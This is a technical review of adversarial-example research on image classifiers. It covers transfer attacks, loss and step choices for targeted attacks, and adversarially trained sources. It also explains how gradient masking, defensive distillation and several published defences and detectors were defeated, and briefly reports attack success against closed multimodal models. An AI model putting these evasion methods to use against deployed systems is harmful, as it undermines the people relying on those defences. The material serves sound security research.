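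A large margin on the averaged logits doesn't guarantee that every source model is fooled. If one model has a margin of 10 for some wrong class and the other has a margin of −2 for the same class, the average is 4. A model with a larger logit scale also has more influence on the average, even when the models are weighted equally.

Dong and colleagues then attacked networks that had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which is meant to resist transferred examples by including attacks computed on other models in the training data. With six source models and 20 steps, momentum I-FGSM fooled the held-out defended networks 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the time, compared with 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9% for plain I-FGSM. The six sources included the other two defended networks, so the attacker had models very similar to the target. With ordinary Inception v3 as the only source, momentum I-FGSM had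 succeeded at most 15.2% of the time.

The success of more recent attacks also depends on the number and variety of source models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that its attacks on leading multimodal models, which process images and text, succeeded 81.4% of the time on average with three source models and 60.0% with one. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the baseline ensemble attack used four convolutional networks and fooled each of them more than 99% of the time, but fooled the vision transformer ViT only 32.2% of the time. The four networks belong to the same family, so they may share quirks that ViT lacks.

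### Aiming for a chosen label

In targeted attacks, a single step almost always fails. Dong and colleagues used FGSM to produce a chosen label, with six source models and a budget of 48, and it succeeded less than 1% of the time even on the sources. Momentum I-FGSM with 20 steps succeeded more than 99% of the time on the sources, but only 11% to 18% of the time on held-out ordinary networks.

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued that researchers had been stopping targeted attacks too early, typically after 20 steps or fewer. They ran the attacks for 300 steps and compared cross-entropy with the logit loss, which maximises the target class's logit. The table shows the share of 1,000 images that each target model assigned to the target class, with ResNet-50 as the source and an L∞ budget of 16.

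| Loss | Steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 26.9% | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 100 | 39.4% | 27.3% | 3.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 300 | 42.6% | 30.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit | 20 | 29.3% | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Logit | 100 | 63.3% | 55.7% | 7.2% |
| Logit | 300 | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |

After 20 steps, the logit and cross-entropy losses had fairly similar success rates. By 300 steps, the logit loss was far ahead on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, as expected if softmax saturation had stopped cross-entropy from raising the target class's logit. Extra steps helped much less when the source was a poor match. With Inception v3 as the source, even the logit loss reached only 2.9% to 5.3% after 300 steps.

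In a more controlled comparison, Weng and colleagues varied the temperature T, which sets the margin at which cross-entropy stalls. They kept the source model (again ResNet-50), the L∞ budget and the number of steps (300) the same. The rates are averages over five runs.

| Target model | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 20 | T = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | 19.5% | 42.7% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 72.3% |
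| VGG-16 | 11.0% | 29.1% | 53.9% | 66.1% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 10.7% |

Transfer rose steeply up to T = 5 and then fell slightly. This strongly supports the claim that confidence helps targeted transfer, at least at first, but it isn't conclusive because Weng and colleagues did not report L2 distances and plotted margins for only some temperatures. The best temperature also depended on the source. With VGG-16 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the target, transfer was 7.8% at T = 5 and 13.8% at T = 20.

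The margin can't be the whole explanation. Weng and colleagues also tried a loss that maximises only the cosine between the image's features and the target class's weights, so lengthening the feature vector doesn't improve the loss. Its transfer rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 77.2%, above the 71.8% they measured for the logit loss. They could not explain why its examples almost never transferred from VGG-16.

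In the targeted attacks that Zhao and colleagues ran with the Carlini-Wagner loss, raising κ generally improved transfer up to a point and then made it worse. The logit loss gave better transfer at every κ they tried. They suggest that the Carlini-Wagner loss is less effective because it also pushes down other classes, which is unnecessary. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the good results of temperature scaling, which also takes the other classes into account.

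The benefit of the logit loss over cross-entropy depends on how highly the source model ranks the target class. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the second-ranked class, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. For the last-ranked class, the figures were 25.1% and 52.8%. In a similar test by Weng and colleagues, the logit loss gave almost the same results as in the first study, but cross-entropy reached only 77.4% for the second-ranked class and 7.0% for the last. Both studies found a large benefit for low-ranked classes, but they disagree on whether the logit loss helps with the second-ranked one.

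Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 adversarial images per loss to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. The logit loss produced the chosen label 18 times and cross-entropy 7 times, but the correct label disappeared from the service's answers 51 times with each loss. The logit loss seems to have made the images look more like the chosen class to the service than cross-entropy did, but no less like their original class.

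### Why long runs help one attack and harm another

These findings are compatible because targeted and untargeted attacks have to change the target model's output in different ways. An untargeted attack only has to weaken the evidence for the correct class, and many perturbation directions do that. The first gradient already contains some directions that the models share, and later steps may mostly add ones specific to the source model. A targeted attack has to make another network predict one particular class. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the change, the perturbations developed visible features of the target class. Building up such features takes many steps, and other networks are likely to respond to them too.

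Targeted attacks accordingly need more steps than untargeted ones, typically about 300 rather than 10, according to *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024). An untargeted attack may thus start overfitting within ten steps, when a targeted attack has barely begun.

The long targeted runs also used methods meant to reduce overfitting. Zhao and colleagues randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient (a method called diverse inputs). Resizing may remove a pattern that depends on the exact position of a few pixels, but a shape that resembles the target class remains. They also used momentum and a method that smooths the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image. Diverse inputs alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while either of the other two alone made little difference. Their results therefore don't show that 300 steps of plain I-FGSM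 would transfer well.

A targeted attack can stall when it uses cross-entropy, and replacing that loss lets it keep improving. Untargeted cross-entropy doesn't stall in this way, so plain I-FGSM can keep fitting the source model for as long as it runs.

### Flat regions and stopping early

High confidence is less useful if a small shift of the loss surface would remove it. Suppose the target's margin surface has the same shape as the source's but is shifted by one unit of distance. One example sits on a narrow peak, where its source margin is 10 and falls by 12 per unit. Another sits on a broad plateau, where its source margin is 6 and falls by 1 per unit. Their margins on the target are −2 and 5, so only the less confident example transfers.

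An attack can search for plateaus by computing each gradient at the point of lowest confidence within a small distance of the current image, instead of at the image itself. This produces an image with somewhat lower confidence but a higher minimum confidence nearby. The bound in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* also favours plateaus.

Stopping early is a simpler precaution, but the best number of steps depends on the source and target. *LGV* (2022) trains the source network for ten more epochs (passes through the training data), saves four sets of weights per epoch, and uses this collection of networks as the new source. I-FGSM's transfer from the collection peaked at about 50 steps on targets from the ResNet family, but was already falling by then on Inception v1 and v3. From the original single network, transfer peaked at about 50 steps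 on every target.

The result for the single network conflicts with the decline that Dong and colleagues saw within ten steps. This may be because they made the steps smaller as the number of steps increased, so a longer run couldn't move any pixel further in total. With a fixed step size, a longer run can use more of the budget. In either case, an attacker without access to the target can choose when to stop by testing on a spare model that isn't one of the sources.

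Targeted attacks on current commercial systems show a plateau as well. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports tests on six multimodal models, each with 100 pairs of source and target images. The average success rate rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, then was 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. All six models were harder to fool at 400 steps than at 300, but two were easier to fool at 500 than at 300. The differences after 300 steps are small, and chance could explain much of them. The attack matches the features of a target image, so it has no class margin to compare with κ.

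Extra steps also do not make up for a method that transfers poorly. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) tested attacks on segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. PGD fell behind a method that adapts the source model during the attack, by an average of 26% with 20 steps and 41% with 40 steps.

### Choosing a different source

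Adversarially trained sources show even more directly that lower confidence on the source can accompany better transfer. These networks are less sensitive to small input changes, so an attack with a given perturbation budget should reach a smaller margin on them than on ordinary networks. Yet Springer and colleagues found that adversarial examples from slightly robust networks can transfer better.

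*Defense That Attacks* tests this with much stronger adversarial training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa trained 36 architectures and used four small ones as sources, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, using a momentum attack that averages gradients over versions of the image ranging from black to full brightness. The table shows the targets' accuracy on the resulting examples, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

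| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained sources did better against both groups, by a large margin against adversarially trained targets but by only about six percentage points against ordinary ones. The figures can be compared fairly within each column but not between columns, because they do not correct for the lower accuracy on unaltered images that adversarial training usually causes.

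Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, reached a different conclusion about undefended targets. They ran nine attacks on 181 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Against undefended ImageNet models, undefended sources reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points more than the best defended source did, and on CIFAR-10 the gap was 49 points. Against defended targets, defended sources did better, but the weakest of them led undefended sources by only 1.7 points on ImageNet and 4.6 on CIFAR-10. How robust the defended source was made little difference.

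The difference in budgets probably explains much of the disagreement. Fenaux and colleagues allowed changes of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their defended models came from a benchmark that tests robustness at those same budgets. An attacker can find few useful changes of that size on a source built to resist them. At 16/255, the attacker can change the broader patterns that robust networks rely on, and ordinary networks respond to those patterns too. This explanation needs testing, because the studies also used different attacks and training methods, and neither reported margins.

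A source's defence can also be too weak to help transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes an attack on a source that first cleans the image with a diffusion model, which removes noise in steps. With one cleaning step, many attack directions still worked on the source, and transfer was lower. Transfer improved up to three steps and then levelled off. This fits the idea that a good source blocks attack directions that would work only on itself.

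### One step against a random forest

A recent study of malware detection appears to extend the advantage of one-step attacks beyond images. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest of 200 trees, using a small neural network as the source. They trained the network on the forest's own labels, with each program represented by 30 numerical features. FGSM's highest success rate against the forest was 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for ten-step PGD. FGSM was ahead at all eight budgets, which they attribute to PGD overfitting the neural network.

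Their figures don't establish this. Alevcan and colleagues report a transferability score, the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. At a budget of 0.15, FGSM succeeded 52.9% of the time on the forest with a score of 0.802, and PGD succeeded 43.7% of the time with a score of 0.663. Both imply a success rate of about 66% on the source, as do the results for both attacks at every other budget, so PGD was no better at fooling the source. It is also odd that this rate stayed constant while the budget grew twentyfold, particularly since they describe it as rising.

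A simpler explanation is that PGD's changes were 21% smaller on average, measured by L2 distance. An attack that moves every feature by the full budget will cross more of the trees' thresholds. The success rates also include programs that the forest misclassified before any attack, about 12% of the test set. The attacks altered the numerical features directly and did not produce working programs, so success against a real detector could be lower.

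## What does gradient masking hide, and why does a transferred attack get through?

Gradient masking hides the direction in which an attacker should change an image, but it doesn't necessarily move the decision boundary. A transfer attack gets the direction from another model, so the attacker doesn't need the masked model's gradients and only has to give it the finished image to classify.

### A classifier with no gradient

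Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a simple construction. Take any undefended network and round every pixel before it enters the network, using

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number. A pixel of 0.5000 becomes 128/255, and so does a pixel of 0.5001. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient of the combined classifier is zero almost everywhere. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original picture.

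The rounding gives no protection. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as a multiple of 1/255, and h leaves those values unchanged, so the defended and undefended classifiers give every stored image the same label. An attacker can compute adversarial examples on the undefended network and save them as image files. The defended network will mislabel every file that the undefended one does. Goodfellow used this construction to criticise CLEVER, a score that uses gradients sampled around an image to estimate how large a change a classifier can withstand. By that score, the rounded classifier would appear extremely robust.

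The alignment formula of Demontis and colleagues fails for masked targets. It multiplies the budget by the length of the target's gradient at the original image, so it predicts no transfer when that gradient is zero. The formula assumes the loss is linear, but a masked loss is flat at almost every point even though it rises over longer distances. Transfer depends on whether the source's gradient points in a direction where the target's loss rises over those distances.

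### How gradients become useless

Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of gradient masking. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding, or because its calculations are numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, for example by transforming the image at random before classifying it. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, but the classifier then uses another. Vanishing and exploding gradients often arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row before classifying the image, which amounts to one very deep network. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and if each pass doubles it, it grows by the same factor.

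Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) examined an Inception v3 network trained on one-step adversarial examples. Such a network can lower its training loss either by becoming harder to fool or by changing its gradients so that the one-step attack produces only weak examples. This network's gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss was not flat around the images, but the gradients were a poor guide for an attacker. Examples computed on another Inception network still fooled it.

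In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) found unintended gradient masking in digit classifiers they trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. The method caps each example's influence on the parameter updates and adds random noise. Against one network with strong noise and a high cap, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100% success, even with an L∞ budget of 0.3. An earlier group had taken such a plateau as a sign of robustness.

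Boenisch and colleagues then tried the boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's labels and takes a random walk along the decision boundary towards the original image. Within an L2 distance of 1, it fooled the same network on 98.3% of digits and an ordinary network on 19.1%. The private networks had more gradients of exactly zero than ordinary networks, and in one layer their remaining gradients ranged from −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10.

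Masking can also distort the results of stronger white-box attacks. Against another of their networks, the boundary attack succeeded on 95.3% of digits within the same distance. Yet the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a larger change on this network than on an ordinary one (1.34 versus 1.20), so that attack alone would have made the network look slightly more robust.

### Signs of masking

A classifier with sound gradients should become easier to fool as the attacker gains information, steps or budget. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

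- A one-step white-box attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- A white-box attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images, although it could simply turn them into pictures of another class.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more nearby points finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

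Boenisch and colleagues add that, without masking, attack success should rise with the number of steps, and a white-box attack should beat transfer from a similar source model. Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not reveal every case of masking. Comparing one-step and iterative attacks is a valid test only on the model whose gradients the attacker computes. If one-step FGSM beats iterative I-FGSM on a separate target model, I-FGSM may have overfitted to the source model, even if no gradients are masked.

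The clearest sign of gradient masking is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. *SOAR* (2020), which proposes a training penalty meant to make networks more robust, reports an extreme case. On CIFAR-10, one version of the method kept 89.24% accuracy under white-box PGD, close to its accuracy on unaltered images, but only 2.86% on transferred examples. The lower figure is the better measure of that network's robustness. Another version, which started its search for adversarial directions from a different point, had about as many non-zero gradient elements as an adversarially trained network.

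*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes the same comparison using SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes by querying the model at randomly shifted inputs. Two defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, showed signs of masking in these tests.

### Getting around the mask with a substitute

Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking" in the paper that introduced their substitute attack. One of their examples was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. This classifier has no gradient to follow, but adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of it often fool it. They argued that the weakness is general, because an attacker can find the directions in which a model is sensitive without getting them from that model.

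To test this, they adversarially trained digit classifiers with FGSM at two budgets, then used FGSM to attack each one both directly and through a substitute trained on its labels. The last two columns give the share of examples the defended network mislabelled.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | White-box attack | Attack through the substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
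| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

When the network was trained with the smaller budget, ε = 0.15, the substitute attack succeeded much more often than white-box FGSM, which used the network's own gradients. The highest rate, 71.25%, came from an attack with ε = 0.4. Changes so much larger than those seen in training would be expected to fool the network, so the evidence for masking is that white-box FGSM did much worse at the same ε.

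With the larger training budget, the substitute's advantage disappeared. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against tiny changes only masks the gradient, while training against larger, "finite" changes gives protection that a transfer attack can't bypass. Training against tiny changes makes the network's loss uninformative close to each training image but leaves the decision boundary near enough for an attacker to cross. Larger changes push the boundary further out.

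That conclusion depends on FGSM, a weak one-step attack that was also used in training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* later found that networks can learn to defeat one-step attacks by masking their gradients. The low white-box rates with ε = 0.3 in training therefore don't rule out masking, and an iterative white-box attack might have done better in every row.

Papernot and colleagues did not measure confidence in this experiment. In separate tests on an undefended digit classifier, they used an attack that changes a limited number of pixels, and raised the limit from 7.14% of the image to 28.57%. The average transfer rate rose from 14.70% to 55.53%. They explained that larger changes raise the substitute's confidence in the wrong label and make the target more likely to be wrong too. This is an early statement of the claim that higher confidence improves transfer, but the tests do not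 separate the effect of confidence from the effect of larger changes.

### How defensive distillation works

Defensive distillation is the best-documented case of masking. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a technique for compressing large networks into smaller ones. It relies on a softmax with a temperature T:

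Fᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. The ordinary softmax has T = 1, and a higher temperature evens out the probabilities. At T = 100, the earlier example's logits of 4, 2 and 1 give almost equal probabilities of 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network, called the teacher, with its softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at temperature T, and record its probabilities as "soft" labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
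3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and use it to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues hoped that soft labels would stop the second network from fitting the training images too tightly, and that the result would be a smoother function. They also had a mathematical argument. The derivative of the probability of class i with respect to pixel j is

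∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

The factor 1/T makes the network less sensitive to its input as the temperature T rises, provided the logits stay the same. Training was expected to build this lower sensitivity into the weights, so that it would remain when T was set back to 1.

Defensive distillation looked very effective in its first tests, which used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount, and here it was limited to 112 input values. On MNIST, it produced the chosen label in 95.89% of attempts without distillation, 24.67% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% without distillation to 5.11% at T = 100. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tested FGSM on MNIST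 with ε = 0.3 and found that distillation cut its success rate from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients an attacker would use. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of 10,000 images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother. But they computed the gradients with 32-bit numbers, which can't represent positive values much below 10⁻⁴⁵ and lose precision well before that, so many of those gradients had probably been rounded to zero.

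### Where the gradient goes

The logits grow as T rises, although the mathematical argument assumes they stay the same. In training, the softmax divides every logit by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits (their L1 norm) on MNIST and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a network distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large.

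Suppose an ordinary network outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1 for a picture of the digit 3. A distilled network needs logits of 400, 200 and 100 to produce the same probabilities at T = 100. When the defender sets the temperature to 1, the gap of 200 between the two highest logits is no longer divided by 100, so the second class gets a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero.

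In an untargeted attack on cross-entropy, the gradient is a sum of terms, each multiplied by the probability of one wrong class. If all those probabilities round to zero, the gradient is exactly zero. This happens when the logit gap reaches about 104, which corresponds to a gap of only about 1 in an ordinary network. A targeted attack on cross-entropy should in theory have a large gradient, because the target class has such a low probability. In practice, a program that computes the probability before taking its logarithm rounds that probability to zero and loses the gradient.

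Rescaling the logits doesn't change a classifier's decisions, so changing the temperature in the fourth step only removes the gradient. Any real protection that distillation offers must come from training on soft labels.

Some attacks failed for other reasons. One version of JSMA uses the logits and so avoids the softmax, but it gives all changes in logits equal weight. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and another class's by 15, the attack doesn't change that pixel, even when the other class would still have no chance of winning. Distillation makes this worse by enlarging the logits of irrelevant classes. Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM still failed after the attacker divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. Distillation may also have changed the direction of the gradients near the training images, in which case rounding was not the only form of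 masking.

### Breaking distillation through the logits

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, adapted JSMA to distilled networks with a few lines of mathematics, although Papernot and colleagues had argued that even an attacker who knew about distillation would have no clear way to adapt to it. They divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, which restored the gradient, and made two small changes to how the attack chooses pixels. On a network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack produced the chosen label for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. Because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, these results don't show that distillation made the network weaker, but they give no sign of added protection either.

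In the paper that introduced κ, Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which doesn't depend on the softmax, succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the average L2 distance for a random target class was 1.76 for an ordinary network and 2.2 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.33 and 0.60. Carlini and Wagner say distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the image is only about 0.01 per colour value.

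They then trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as in the original study, but the distance to the adversarial examples their own attack found had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). If higher temperatures had made the networks more robust, that distance should have risen. An attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it is hard to see how a strong increase in robustness could have left that limit unchanged.

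Older attacks may have been more effective than this account suggests. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks, including a targeted version of the gradient sign method, can also get past defensive distillation.

### Breaking distillation by transfer

Carlini and Wagner presented transfer as a second, separate way to break distillation. They computed adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network, raising κ from 0 to 40, and tested the examples on a network distilled at T = 100. The transfer rate reached 100% at κ = 40. Against an undefended target, it was already close to 100% at κ = 20.

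Raising the margin κ on the source model increased transfer, and the transferred examples got past a defence that masks its gradients. The attack doesn't use the target's gradients at any κ, so masking them is irrelevant whether κ is 0 or 40. A larger κ helps because it makes transfer more likely, which it also does when the target has no mask, so the result doesn't show that high confidence is especially effective against masking.

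Papernot and colleagues had already fooled distilled networks without setting a confidence level. They trained substitutes on the labels of networks distilled at T = 5, 10 and 100, then used FGSM on the substitutes to craft adversarial examples. The attack worked at every temperature, although FGSM applied directly to the distilled networks failed. Labels don't reveal the size of the logits, so a substitute can learn roughly where the boundary lies without learning the inflated logits that hide the gradient. FGSM with a large budget may well have produced confident errors on the substitute, but Papernot and colleagues did not report margins.

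### Why did the distilled network require a higher κ?

Carlini and Wagner call the difference between κ = 20 and κ = 40 interesting but do not explain it, so what follows is interpretation.

The distilled network's huge logits don't force the attacker to use more confidence. In the linear picture, the target margin was a · (κ + m̂) − m. Multiplying the target's logits by 100 multiplies both the slope a and the target's initial lead m by 100, so the margin becomes positive at the same κ. If a = 0.5 and the lead is 6 on both models, this happens at κ = 6, and it still does when a rises to 50 and the target's lead to 600.

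A more plausible reason is that the distilled network's boundary is further away. The white-box distances on MNIST rose by a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.2. In Chen and colleagues' data, examples at κ = 20 that transferred to a distilled network had an average L2 distance of 3.32. A quarter more is 4.15, the average at κ = 30. By this rough estimate, the greater distance accounts for about half of the increase in κ. The estimate combines two studies and assumes that the source's direction of attack works equally well against both targets.

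That assumption may be wrong. A network trained on soft labels learns from different information than one trained on ordinary labels, so its gradients may be less well aligned with those of an ordinary source, even after the attacker corrects for scale. The attacker would then need a larger source margin. Nobody measured the alignment between the networks in this experiment, but it would be straightforward to do so because dividing the distilled network's logits by T restores a usable gradient.

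The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. Transfer to the undefended target levelled off close to 100% at κ = 20, whereas the figure for the distilled target is the κ at which transfer reached 100%. If the last few digits were unusually hard to transfer, they alone could account for much of the gap. A fairer comparison would use the κ at which half of the examples transfer. For a distilled target, Chen and colleagues' results put that point a little above κ = 20, where 44.4% of their Carlini-Wagner examples transferred. This suggests that distilled networks do need a higher κ, although Chen and colleagues may have used a different source model and chosen target classes differently from the original experiment.

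### The response from distillation's inventors

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that both white-box and transfer attacks had succeeded against defensive distillation. They attributed the defence's failure against white-box attacks to gradient masking, since distillation had destroyed the gradients that earlier attacks relied on but had not reduced the network's errors.

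Their revised method keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It runs the first network about 20 times on each training image, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time, and measures how much the logits vary. The second network learns to assign uncertain inputs to an extra "outlier" class. Its accuracy on MNIST was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network.

Papernot and McDaniel used transferred attacks to check for gradient masking. They made adversarial examples on both defended and undefended source models with the same architecture and training data as the target. The error rates were similar to those under white-box attack, which they took as evidence that the new defence did not rely on hidden gradients. It resisted many FGSM and JSMA examples with an L2 distance below 4, but larger changes increasingly got through. In the white-box test, an optimisation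 attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work still succeeded for κ between 2 and 2.5.

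## Which other defences did high-confidence examples defeat, and was confidence the cause?

High-confidence examples got past several methods for detecting adversarial examples, and for at least two of these methods the attacks' success clearly depended on κ. Most defences that masked their gradients failed instead because attackers found a usable gradient and attacked them directly.

### Repairing the gradient

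Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven masked gradients, and the other two used adversarial training. The team broke six of the seven, one of them only partly, using three techniques for recovering a gradient.

Backward pass differentiable approximation lets an attacker estimate a gradient through operations that have no useful slope. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get its output, but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. Many defences clean the image with a function g that changes it only slightly, then pass the result to an ordinary classifier f. Because the change is small, the attacker can compute the gradient as if g returned its input unchanged, which means using f's gradient at the cleaned image g(x). For example, if Goodfellow's rounding defence changes a pixel from 0.5000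 to 0.502, the attacker computes the undefended network's gradient with the pixel at 0.502 and uses it to adjust the original pixel. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and this technique reduced it to 9%.

Expectation over transformation attacks randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws to find a direction that works for most of them. Stochastic activation pruning switches neurons off at random, and its designers had tested it only with one-step attacks. Averaging ten draws at each step reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each photograph. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left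 32.8% accuracy. Averaging over the full range of patterns left 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. They also reduced accuracy to 0% for a defence that rebuilds each photograph from patches of clean images, by combining averaging with a smooth substitute.

Reparameterisation helps an attacker when a defence runs a long optimisation on each input, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence should leave unchanged, and searches over z. The gradient then passes through h instead of the long optimisation. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each digit with the closest image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched among the generator's own images and found adversarial examples for every digit,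 1.46 times as far from the originals as those for an undefended network. The attack would have worked if the defence had left these images unchanged, as a perfect version would, but it failed because the actual defence moved them slightly. A second attack, which used a smooth substitute for the defence, succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN counts as only partly broken.

Athalye and colleagues built all six attacks using the defended model itself, rather than transferring examples from another model, and they did not compare levels of confidence. Their results therefore don't show that high-confidence examples defeat masking because of their confidence.

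### Thermometer encoding

In one of the six cases, thermometer encoding, transfer had already shown that the defence masked gradients. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so the gradient is zero, as with rounding.

The designers built an attack for encoded images and used it in adversarial training. Under that white-box attack, the network kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, so 80% overstated the network's robustness.

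The transfer result also overstated the defence's robustness. Transfer had revealed the problem, but Athalye and colleagues lowered accuracy much further, to 30%, by replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp when computing the gradient. A network trained adversarially without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool. They attribute this to the weak attack used in training. They give no confidence figures for the transferred examples.

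### The local intrinsic dimensionality detector

Athalye and colleagues relied on high confidence only against a detector that uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours are spread. Ma and colleagues, who proposed it, meant it as a tool for studying adversarial examples and not as a defence. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest images in a batch of ordinary ones, in increasing order, the estimate is

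LID(x) = −[(1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹

LID is high when no neighbour is much closer than the others. Three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. The detector computes LID from the activations in each layer of the classifier and combines the results using logistic regression.

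An attacker gains little by following the LID detector's gradient, because different images become the nearest neighbours as the input changes. Ma and colleagues tried this and never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made high-confidence examples on the classifier. With ε = 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the examples as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

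This attack didn't involve transfer between classifiers. The detector leaves the classifier and its gradients unchanged, so the attacker can fool the classifier directly and only has to avoid detection. Athalye and colleagues also did not report how the same attack performed at low confidence. One of the detectors they tested was trained on Carlini-Wagner examples with small L2 distances, whereas their attack minimised L∞ distance. This difference may have helped the attack too.

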